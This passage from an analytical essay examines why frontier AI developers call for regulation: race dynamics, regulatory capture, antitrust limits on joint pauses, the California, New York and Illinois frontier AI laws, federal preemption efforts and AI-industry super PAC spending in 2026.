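The small developers close. If half of their combined $1 billion in sales moves to the large developer, and it keeps 40 cents of each additional dollar as profit, it earns an extra $200 million. After paying $25 million to comply, it is $175 million better off. It would break even if it gained only $62.5 million of the lost sales. But if lawmakers exempt firms with revenue below $500 million, the small developers survive and the large one is $25 million worse off.

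Philip Morris, which sold about half of America's cigarettes, backed the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco. Its smaller competitors Reynolds and Lorillard opposed the law, partly because advertising restrictions do the least harm to the best-known brand.

In frontier AI, a fixed cost of $25 million would deter few serious competitors, because they already spend billions on computing power. A licensing requirement is a greater threat to them, because an agency can delay or refuse the licence. The threat is greatest for developers that let anyone download their models, because they cannot recall downloaded copies if the agency later withdraws the licence.

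Such rules are easier to pass when someone else supplies a moral reason for them. Yandle called this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales because they objected to drinking, and bootleggers supported them because the bans removed their legal competition for a day. A politician could please both groups while citing only the Baptists' moral reason. In Yandle's account of the 2023 testimony, Altman plays both parts, since he may have been sincere about the danger, but his company could also have gained by helping to write standards for everyone else.

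Neither group has to deceive the other, as the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out in an analysis of AI regulation. It adds that executives may share the advocates' fears. The advocates mainly care about the goal, which leaves the firms free to bargain over the means. For example, when Congress tightened air-pollution rules in 1977, environmentalists and eastern producers of high-sulphur coal both supported requiring new power plants to install scrubbers, even if the plants could have cut pollution more cheaply by burning cleaner western coal.

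### How a common rule could end a race

A developer could also want regulation, whatever its effect on small competitors, because it would be better off if all developers had to stop racing. In the two-firm game in the previous section, each firm raced whatever the other did, but a penalty on racing left both better off. A selfish firm in that position would vote for the penalty and still race until it took effect. Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause and then called for rules on everyone, which fits this pattern.

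*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), examines when firms would slow down without government intervention. In the model, each of two firms chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time in response to what the other has done. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits could happen at any moment.

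Each firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability rises. If both race instead of keeping pace with safety research, their capabilities grow faster by 1 − *g*, so their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). But a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up a larger amount of profit growth, (1 − *g*)α, because the rival still takes its customers. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with the "effective hazard", roughly the rate at which disaster would occur if both firms raced.

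When the hazard is below the smaller amount, the firms race, and they earn more by racing together than by pacing together. Above the larger amount, pacing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing only its own strategy. Constant racing is not an equilibrium there, because a firm in the lead would gain by slowing down even if its rival always raced. Between the two amounts, either outcome is possible. The ranges below use α = 2 and β = 1, the values in Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations.

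| Speed of safety research, as a share of full development speed | Hazard at which firms race | Hazard at which they may race or pace | Hazard at which they pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | above 1 |
| 90% | below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | above 0.2 |

So faster safety research encourages restraint, because a firm gains less by running ahead of it. But firms race more when a given lead over safety research becomes less dangerous. The simpler static models captured only the second effect, which is why better safety engineering looked discouraging in them.

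In the middle range of hazard, a company has a reason to call publicly for restraint. Both firms would prefer a common slowdown, but neither can bring one about alone if it expects the other to keep racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a rival that always races gets a payoff of 0.3396 if it slows down and then resumes, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. A public appeal could change what the firms expect of each other, and a law could do so more reliably. At a lower hazard, a profit-seeking firm would have no reason to want a common slowdown, and an appeal would achieve nothing. If executives privately think the danger is small, their support for pacing has to come from conscience or some other commercial advantage.

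Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival sees a new capability only when the firm deploys it, after a delay *L*. A firm that secretly races builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* in that time, and keeps it even if the rival starts racing as soon as it finds out. With *g* at 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever capabilities exceed what safety research can handle, their formula implies that pacing can survive a delay of up to about 0.61 units of time. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to about 0.09. Above the middle range, firms can sustain pacing whatever the delay.

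Evaluators inside each company could shorten the delay, and the two economists give METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as an example. This makes the first of Amodei's steps more important than it looks. A company that only wanted to shut out startups would have no reason to let outsiders watch its unreleased work. However, the model contains just two firms, so it cannot show whether a slowdown they both welcome would also keep out a third.

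### Evidence from the two episodes

Both explanations predict that large developers will call for regulation, so the call itself is very weak evidence for either one. The details of what they ask for, and what they do when a legislature acts on the request, are better evidence.

A firm that wants to raise its rivals' costs should oppose exemptions for small companies, since the exemption in the earlier example turned a gain of $175 million into a loss of $25 million. Yet Altman volunteered such an exemption, and Amodei's policy proposals of June 2026 applied only to models above a threshold of computing power, according to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026). This counts against the crudest version of the capture story. The evidence is weaker than it seems, though, because a frontier developer worries most about the competitors just behind it, which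 would also be above the threshold. And as training becomes more efficient, a fixed capability threshold will cover smaller and smaller companies.

A company's proposal for regulation is better evidence of sincerity when the rule would bind that company most. In 2023 OpenAI had the best-known frontier model and would have been among the first to need a licence, but it was well placed to get one. A speed limit would bind Anthropic more tightly, because the company was ahead when Amodei proposed it. But holding every company to the same pace also preserves the leader's lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader waits while its rival catches up. Amodei, by contrast, wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An offer to let competitors catch up would be much stronger evidence that the company was concerned about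 safety.

Anthropic has made some sacrifices before any law required them. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 employees to safety work.

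These steps are real but modest. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, points out that Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, several times the wait Anthropic has set for itself. A firm caught in a race would do this, since each extra day of delay hurts it more when competitors do not wait too, but so would a firm that wanted to slow its rivals. Anthropic's share price rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, so unless other news moved the price, investors evidently did not think the company was giving up much.

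Lobbying on actual bills is the most revealing test of a company's call for regulation, and OpenAI did badly on it. Weeks after Altman's testimony, *Time* magazine reported that the company had privately urged European officials not to classify its general-purpose systems as high-risk. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate hearing that a European-style system of prior approval would be "disastrous".

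A simple explanation for this record is that asking for regulation in 2023 earned OpenAI goodwill and required almost nothing of it, because Congress was unlikely to act quickly, whereas bills with deadlines and penalties would have been expensive. A related motive, according to the R Street Institute, is that companies that expect strict rules try to get involved early so that they can soften them. Altman may also have changed his mind about the danger or about competition with China. The record does not fit the idea that OpenAI wanted licences to keep competitors out, because a company with that aim would have gone on asking for them. It also does not suggest that OpenAI was desperate for a common rule to end the race.

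Anthropic's record is mixed. The company asked for changes to SB 1047 and got several, including one that removed the state's power to sue over poor safety practices before they had caused harm. Amodei then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* treats this as waffling. Anthropic appears to have behaved like an ordinary company that supports regulation in principle but wants the rules it must obey to be milder.

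With the 2026 proposal, Anthropic has so far asked for less protection than a company seeking regulatory capture would want. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go beyond federal safety rules in most areas, and that a company that complies with a federal law should still be liable if its carelessness causes harm. These positions would leave Anthropic exposed to lawsuits and to the laws of fifty states. But they are positions in an essay, and they will be tested when Congress bargains over a bill and Anthropic can trade them away for something it values more.

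Altman and Amodei both expressed concern about AI before they had companies to protect. Altman wrote in 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that governments should regulate the development of superhuman AI. Amodei was publishing research on AI accidents in 2016, well before Anthropic existed. Their concern is therefore probably genuine, but that does not explain why their companies favour one form of regulation over another. People with sincere concerns can also favour rules that benefit them commercially.

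On balance, the race explains the 2026 proposal better than a wish to exclude small competitors does, mainly because of the embedded evaluators. The 2023 proposal is harder to attribute to either motive, because OpenAI turned against its own idea so quickly.

### The critics and their interests

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used Yandle's theory against the AI companies in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He described the bootleggers as chief executives who wanted a cartel of government-approved suppliers, safe from startups and open-source software. His business partner Ben Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow, who agree on little else, similarly warned in 2026 about protection for established firms. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at R Street, opposed AI licensing on the same grounds, and the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in 2025 that AI safety rules run a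 serious risk of capture.

Amodei's essay drew the charge from both left and right. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argued in the conservative *Washington Examiner* that Anthropic needed to keep its place in an "effective oligopoly". Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wanted regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

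David Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, granted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a companion post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he observed that Amodei had not delayed the share sale despite his alarm. He also rejected Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors matter because the government can punish a bank that ignores them, but METR cannot punish anyone. This is the most useful of these objections because Congress could address it by giving the evaluators' findings legal force.

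Accusations of capture can also serve commercial interests. Andreessen and Horowitz run a firm that invests in AI startups, which stand to gain if governments leave AI alone. A company that opposes a rule has good reason to say it favours competitors, since this sounds better than complaining about the cost. The fair response is to be equally suspicious of both sides and to ask who would pay for each clause. Agreeing that capture is a danger also doesn't settle what to do instead. Noah concludes that other people should write the rules, while the R Street Institute would rely on private bodies such as insurers and standards organisations. Its analysis mentions credit-rating agencies as a model, but they are a poor one. Before 2008 they took fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they rated, and gave top marks to many securities that later collapsed.

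The R Street analysis also contains evidence against its own warning. It reports that five or six companies have taken turns at the frontier, with about ten more close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by around 80 per cent since 2023. It argues that strong competition gives the leaders more reason to seek protection. That may be so, but the same evidence shows that they had not obtained much protection after three years of asking for regulation.

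### The antitrust obstacle

A joint slowdown is legally risky because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against the harm to competition, but they normally condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without considering its purpose. A joint pause closely resembles that kind of agreement. The legal scholar Felstead (2026) examined this risk in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* after Anthropic said in June that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

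A court that did consider the purpose might not accept safety as a defence. An association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which presumes that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe that would harm outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to warn it of years of litigation, triple damages and suits by state attorneys general, who do not have to follow federal enforcement policy.

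The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop, because there is no agreement. It is high if the companies sign a contract with each other, and somewhere in between if they sign separate contracts with a shared auditor. Notification, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause work, but they would also prove in court that the companies had an agreement.

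In theory, the pacing equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model is a way around this, because each firm watches the other and responds without signing anything. American law generally permits competitors to follow one another's lead without an agreement, but the companies would have to be careful even with public invitations. In 2010 the truck-rental company U-Haul settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had used a call with investors to invite a competitor to raise prices. And watching one another would not be enough for firms in the model's lowest range of danger.

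Amodei therefore asks the government to help with coordination. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, because a broad exemption would let the largest developers decide together how much to restrict and could hide ordinary collusion over prices or products. Felstead, who wants to make a pause possible, also opposes a general exemption. He prefers a narrow, conditional one, or a statute that orders developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds. A company that obeys such a statute is not conspiring, and lawmakers rather than the companies would choose the thresholds. Felstead considers the statute the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

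## State laws on frontier AI and the effort to override them

Congress has not passed a law that supervises frontier developers, so the binding American rules come from the states. California's legislature passed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 took much the same approach. The White House and much of the industry have pressed for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Olson's logic suggests that a few well-organised companies should win the fights over both the state bills and preemption. They have helped to weaken the state laws a good deal, but so far they have not got rid of them.

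### The four bills

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, set a standard for how safe a model had to be. Its final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required developers to take reasonable care not to produce a model with an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Developers could not release a model that posed such a risk, and they had to be able to shut down every copy they controlled.

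SB 53 instead requires a large developer to write, publish, and follow its own framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The developer must also publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. The state can fine a company for ignoring its framework or lying about it, but not for writing a weak one. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same structure and adds an annual outside audit. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

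| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed September 2024 | In force January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Main demands | Reasonable care, no release at unreasonable risk, ability to shut down, annual audit | Published framework and model reports | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53, plus annual audit |
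| Computing power used in training | Over 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue at which the full duties apply | No minimum | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
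| Support | Elon Musk; Anthropic, cautiously | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, after amendment | Anthropic |
| Resistance | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Trade groups | Trade groups, Andreessen Horowitz | TechNet, over audits |

The companies fought SB 1047 much harder than its successors. Google told lawmakers the bill would make California one of the world's "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), and more than 130 startup founders signed a letter against it. OpenAI said the bill could "stifle innovation", according to Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024). For SB 53, OpenAI asked Newsom only to let companies comply through federal or European commitments. Anthropic sent representatives to the ceremony where Illinois Governor JB Pritzker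 signed SB 315. The trade group TechNet had objected mainly that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to Carson's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

SB 53's lower penalties help to explain its calmer reception. Under SB 1047, a first violation could have cost a developer 10 per cent of what it spent on computing power to train the model, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2024). For a training run costing $1 billion, that would have been $100 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties and 0.01 per cent for a company with revenue of $10 billion.

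### What lawmakers took out

SB 1047 had already lost much of its force before Newsom vetoed it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the bill as it stood on 20 March 2024, before its first hearing. Wiener made his main concessions on 15 August.

| | 20 March 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Safety statement | Certified under penalty of perjury | Ordinary statement of compliance |
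| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Existing agency, with a new board to oversee it |
| Fines | For any violation | Mainly for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat |
| Court orders | May include deleting a model or shutting it down | Ordinary injunctions, with no mention of deletion or shutdown |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required unless the developer could rule out dangerous capabilities | Required |
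| Outside audit | No fixed requirement | Annual from 2026 |
| Safety plan | Sent to the regulator | Published with redactions |

Wiener gave up powers the state could have used before an accident, and added publicity and audits. Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, presents most of the changes as clarifications in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, as one would expect from a sponsor. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*, an outside summary, notes that liability had shifted to events "after they have happened, rather than before".

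The effect on a company's incentives could be large. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $5 million and the maximum fine for skipping it is $100 million. If the state can fine any violation and has a one in five chance of discovering this one, the expected fine is $20 million, so the developer takes the precaution. If the state can fine only violations that lead to harm, and this one has a one in a thousand chance of doing so, the expected fine is $100,000. The fine then gives the developer almost no reason to take the precaution, though it might still do so to avoid lawsuits or a ruined reputation.

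New York's bill lost its strongest provisions in two stages. The RAISE Act, which Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in early 2025, originally required an outside audit and protected employees who reported dangers. The version the legislature passed in June had neither provision, but it still barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to replace most of it with language close to SB 53. The new language dropped the release ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

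Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of Illinois's SB 315, had also introduced a broader bill, the Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act, which covered chatbot companies as well as frontier developers. SB 315 kept that bill's audits but did not cover chatbot companies. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) classifies SB 315's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan.

### Why disclosure is easier to pass

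In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson offered a way to predict such outcomes. He distinguished four kinds of politics by whether a policy's costs and benefits each fall on a few parties or are spread over many.

| | Concentrated costs | Diffuse costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated benefits** | Interest-group politics: organised groups fight each other | Client politics: a small group quietly gets a favour |
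| **Diffuse benefits** | Entrepreneurial politics: someone must mobilise the public | Majoritarian politics: parties compete for general support |

A strict AI safety law falls into Wilson's entrepreneurial category, because everyone gains a little safety while a few developers bear the costs. Olson's logic implies that such laws should fail, but Wilson argued that they sometimes pass because a politician or campaigner can build a reputation by speaking for the unorganised public, usually after a scandal, as Ralph Nader did with car safety in the 1960s. Wiener, Bores and Didech all filled this role, with help from advocacy groups whose donors had already paid for the organising.

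A disclosure law like SB 53 gives companies little reason to fight it, since it mostly requires the leading developers to keep publishing their safety frameworks. Its sponsor can still tell voters that California regulates frontier AI. In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), David Mayhew argued that legislators who want re-election look for actions they can claim credit for, and often care less about what happens afterwards. Illinois lawmakers, for instance, held a signing ceremony in 2026 for a law that doesn't require the first audits until 2028.

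Opponents also have many chances to stop a bill, which political scientists call veto points. SB 1047 had ten: three committees and a floor vote in each house, a second Senate vote on the Assembly's changes, and the governor's approval. A bill with a 90 per cent chance at each has only a 35 per cent chance of surviving all ten. Its sponsor therefore has a reason to make concessions at every stage, and the obvious ones are the provisions that the richest opponents hate most.

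Concessions did not win SB 1047 more votes, however. The state Senate first passed it by 32 to 1, according to Axios. After the August amendments, the Senate passed it again by 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Between the two votes, the industry had noticed the bill and organised against it.

Governor Newsom, the last veto point, blocked SB 1047. In his SB 1047 Veto Message (2024), he began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected that a law covering only the largest models could create "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, also ignores the setting and uses the same computing threshold, to which it adds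 a revenue threshold. It differs from SB 1047 mainly in what it requires companies to do.

Newsom may have changed his mind for good reasons. He had asked for a more evidence-based policy, and in June 2025 experts he had convened recommended transparency. But a governor also has more to lose than a legislator, because if a large employer leaves the state, voters will blame him rather than one of 120 lawmakers.

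### Where the prediction fails

The pattern suggests that disclosure duties become law while liability and shutdown duties do not. This rule fits the final statutes better than it fits how legislators vote. California's legislature passed a bill with a shutdown duty, which the governor vetoed. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing dangerous models, which the governor negotiated out of the final law. Some legislators may have voted for the strong versions because they expected the governor to soften them, but we can't tell from the votes.

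Illinois is a more serious exception because it requires an annual audit, which goes well beyond disclosure, and both of the earlier states had dropped their audit requirements. One likely reason is that few affected companies have their headquarters in Illinois. The law still covers any developer whose models are accessible to people in the state, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Illinois lawmakers could therefore take credit at home while most of the cost fell on companies in California. Pritzker's own explanation was that Congress had failed to act because many of its members were "captive to special interests".

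Liability provisions can also pass when the victims are identifiable people. In October 2025 Newsom signed SB 243, a separate law that lets people sue the operators of companion chatbots if they are injured by violations of its rules. Parents who blamed chatbots for their children's deaths had campaigned for such rules. SB 315, the Illinois frontier AI measure, gives nobody a private right to sue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The potential victims of a future catastrophe cannot testify at a hearing, which may explain the weakness of frontier laws better than resistance to liability in general.

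The four bills also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three enacted laws as using the same core template. New York and Illinois borrowed from California, so their laws are not independent tests of what a legislature will accept.

Nor do sponsors always get their credit cheaply. An industry-backed super PAC spent heavily against Bores when he ran for Congress.

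### How a weak rule can reduce safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a case in which a weak law is worse than no law. In the model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The two agree on how to divide the revenue. The developer then chooses how much to invest in safety, and the specialist decides how much to add. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

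In the simplest version, revenue equals *r*β₁, where β₁ is the safety of the finished product and *r* is what customers pay for each unit of it. If the developer brings safety to β₀ and receives a share δ of the revenue, the payoffs are

- developer: δ*r*β₁ − *c*₀β₀²
- specialist: (1 − δ)*r*β₁ − *c*₁(β₁ − β₀)²

where *c*₀ and *c*₁ set the cost of safety work for each. The squares mean that each additional unit of safety costs more than the last. The figures below set *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ to 1 and divide the revenue equally.

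| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Finished product must reach 0.49; no rule for the developer | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and finished product 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With no rule, the developer does half the safety work because its own revenue depends on the result. A rule that binds only the specialist requires it to reach a safety level of 0.49 even if the developer has done nothing. The developer therefore stops investing, and the specialist does just enough to comply. Final safety drops from 0.50 to 0.49, even though the law set a minimum.

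The drop can be larger. With these values, the formulas of Laufer and colleagues imply that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to that minimum, a loss of up to a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because the developer would earn less if it cut its investment. Letting the two companies renegotiate their revenue shares after the rule is introduced does not help. In the paper's worked example, the developer then contributes 0.245 but takes 88 per cent of the revenue, the specialist earns nothing, and safety is again 0.49.

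A strong rule on both companies does much better, doubling safety and raising both companies' earnings (last row of the table). As in the race between frontier developers, both gain from a rule that neither would follow alone. Laufer and colleagues suggest this could be why some firms ask for regulation.

The harmful result occurs only if several conditions hold. The rule must bind the company that adapts the model but not the original developer. It must require slightly less safety than the market would have produced, and regulators must enforce it strictly. The adapting company must be able to make up for whatever safety the developer leaves out, and customers must pay more for a safer product.

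SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 fail the first condition because they regulate the original developer. They also set no minimum level of safety. The last two conditions are doubtful too, since a hospital cannot easily remove an AI model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen, and its patients would not pay extra to protect strangers from that pathogen. The theoretical model is therefore a poor argument against these laws. It applies better to the common proposal that governments should regulate how AI is used and not how it is developed. Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored how people used a model was a step toward that approach, and federal policy has since gone further.

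### From the Senate vote to the 2026 drafts

In May 2025 the House of Representatives put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a huge budget bill, where few voters would notice it. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money, but on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Under Wilson's scheme, the ban should have passed quietly. Preemption looks like client politics, since a few companies would gain a great deal and the burden would be spread over the public.

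The companies lost because other organised interests opposed them. State attorneys general, legislators and governors had a large personal stake in keeping their powers, and many were Republicans whom Republican senators could not ignore. Child-safety groups and musicians joined them because they feared losing laws against harmful chatbots and fake voices. In Wilson's terms, this was interest-group politics. But the margin overstates the opposition, because senators who had supported the ban also voted to remove it once it was certain to fail.

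President Trump then turned to a method with only one veto point. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered burdensome. He also threatened in the order to withhold some broadband funds. The order could pressure states but not repeal their laws, because under the US Constitution only federal law overrides state law, and an executive order alone is not such a law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

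On 20 March 2026 the administration sent Congress a legislative framework, which AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) reproduces. Under the framework, states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, but they could not regulate AI development or penalise developers for what others did with their models. Congress would create no new body to make rules for AI. Such a statute would probably override all three frontier laws without replacing them with anything similar. It would also come close to the harmful case in Laufer and colleagues' model, because companies that use AI would still have legal duties while developers would have few.

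In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored a draft AI bill (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). In return, the largest developers would have faced audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

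Their reluctance is understandable because the states would have lost their powers at once, whereas the audits depended on future budgets and on an administration that disliked regulation. A freeze beginning that summer would also have lasted until 2029, so Illinois's first audits might never have taken place.

Congress has still not preempted the state frontier AI laws. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reported in October 2026 that there was no comprehensive federal AI law and that Colorado's AI law was being fought over in court. The three major federal bills on frontier AI proposed by early December would all leave stronger state laws in place.

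### One national rule, and who would gain from it

There is a good case for a single national rule. A catastrophe would affect more than one state, and the federal government knows far more than any state about weapons and foreign hackers. State laws also affect people in other states, who had no vote on them. Carson reports that lawmakers estimate California, New York and Illinois have about 20 per cent of the population but 40 per cent of the American AI market, which makes their rules a national standard in practice. If Illinois could pass an audit requirement because the cost fell on companies elsewhere, other states could impose bad rules for the same reason.

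The cost of complying with many different laws is a weaker argument for overriding them, at least for frontier safety. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the state laws an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common model. The differences are small. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit, and one that complies with Illinois's law will be close to complying with all three. Companies have a stronger complaint about the many state laws on hiring, chatbots and other uses of AI, which have much less in common.

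Companies also have a strategic reason to prefer to fight regulation in Congress. To keep the country free of strict rules, they have to block them in every state, but they can stop a federal bill at any one of many veto points. Suppose they have a 90 per cent chance of blocking a strict law in any one state. If ten states try to pass one, the chance of blocking all ten is 35 per cent. If all fifty try, it is about half of 1 per cent. If a federal law overrode the states, advocates of stricter rules would instead have to get a new bill through Congress.

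This makes it hard to know what a company means when it asks for a national approach. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) asked for one while opposing SB 1047, and mentioned that many of its members had signed voluntary commitments at the White House. *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, a commentary from the same period, proposed the useful test of asking whether OpenAI would support the same bill as a federal law. A company that objects only to inconsistent rules should support the federal version.

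States also want uniform rules, as long as they set the rules. SB 315 prevents Illinois cities from regulating AI. But it lets a developer comply by following a federal law instead, if the state finds that law's audit and reporting duties at least equivalent to its own. Companies that want one national rule could therefore get it in Illinois without federal preemption by persuading Congress to pass a law as strict as SB 315.

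## Super PACs in the 2026 midterm elections

Companies that dislike a bill can lobby the lawmakers in office or help to elect different ones. In the 2026 midterms, people with a financial stake in AI tried to influence who was elected, mostly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Two rival networks formed, and the one that favours stricter rules spent more in the biggest fight between them. Olson's logic implies that only opponents of regulation would have raised the money.

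### Two networks and their money

Leading the Future, a super PAC network started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national standard in place of state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. It supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. In April, the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). In July, however, a tracker run by the newsletter Citation Needed showed $75.8 million in the network's three super PACs. The larger figure may include pledges, or money for an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

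Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later as a counterweight. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, works alongside three super PACs, including one for Democrats (Jobs and Democracy) and one for Republicans (Defending Our Values). The group wants AI companies to disclose more, and it opposes preemption unless Congress passes stronger safeguards. By the end of June it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that, and it gave another $20 million in July.

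Some companies in the industry back super PACs outside the two networks. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Meta has funded super PACs in Texas and California, and that Google and Meta both support another.

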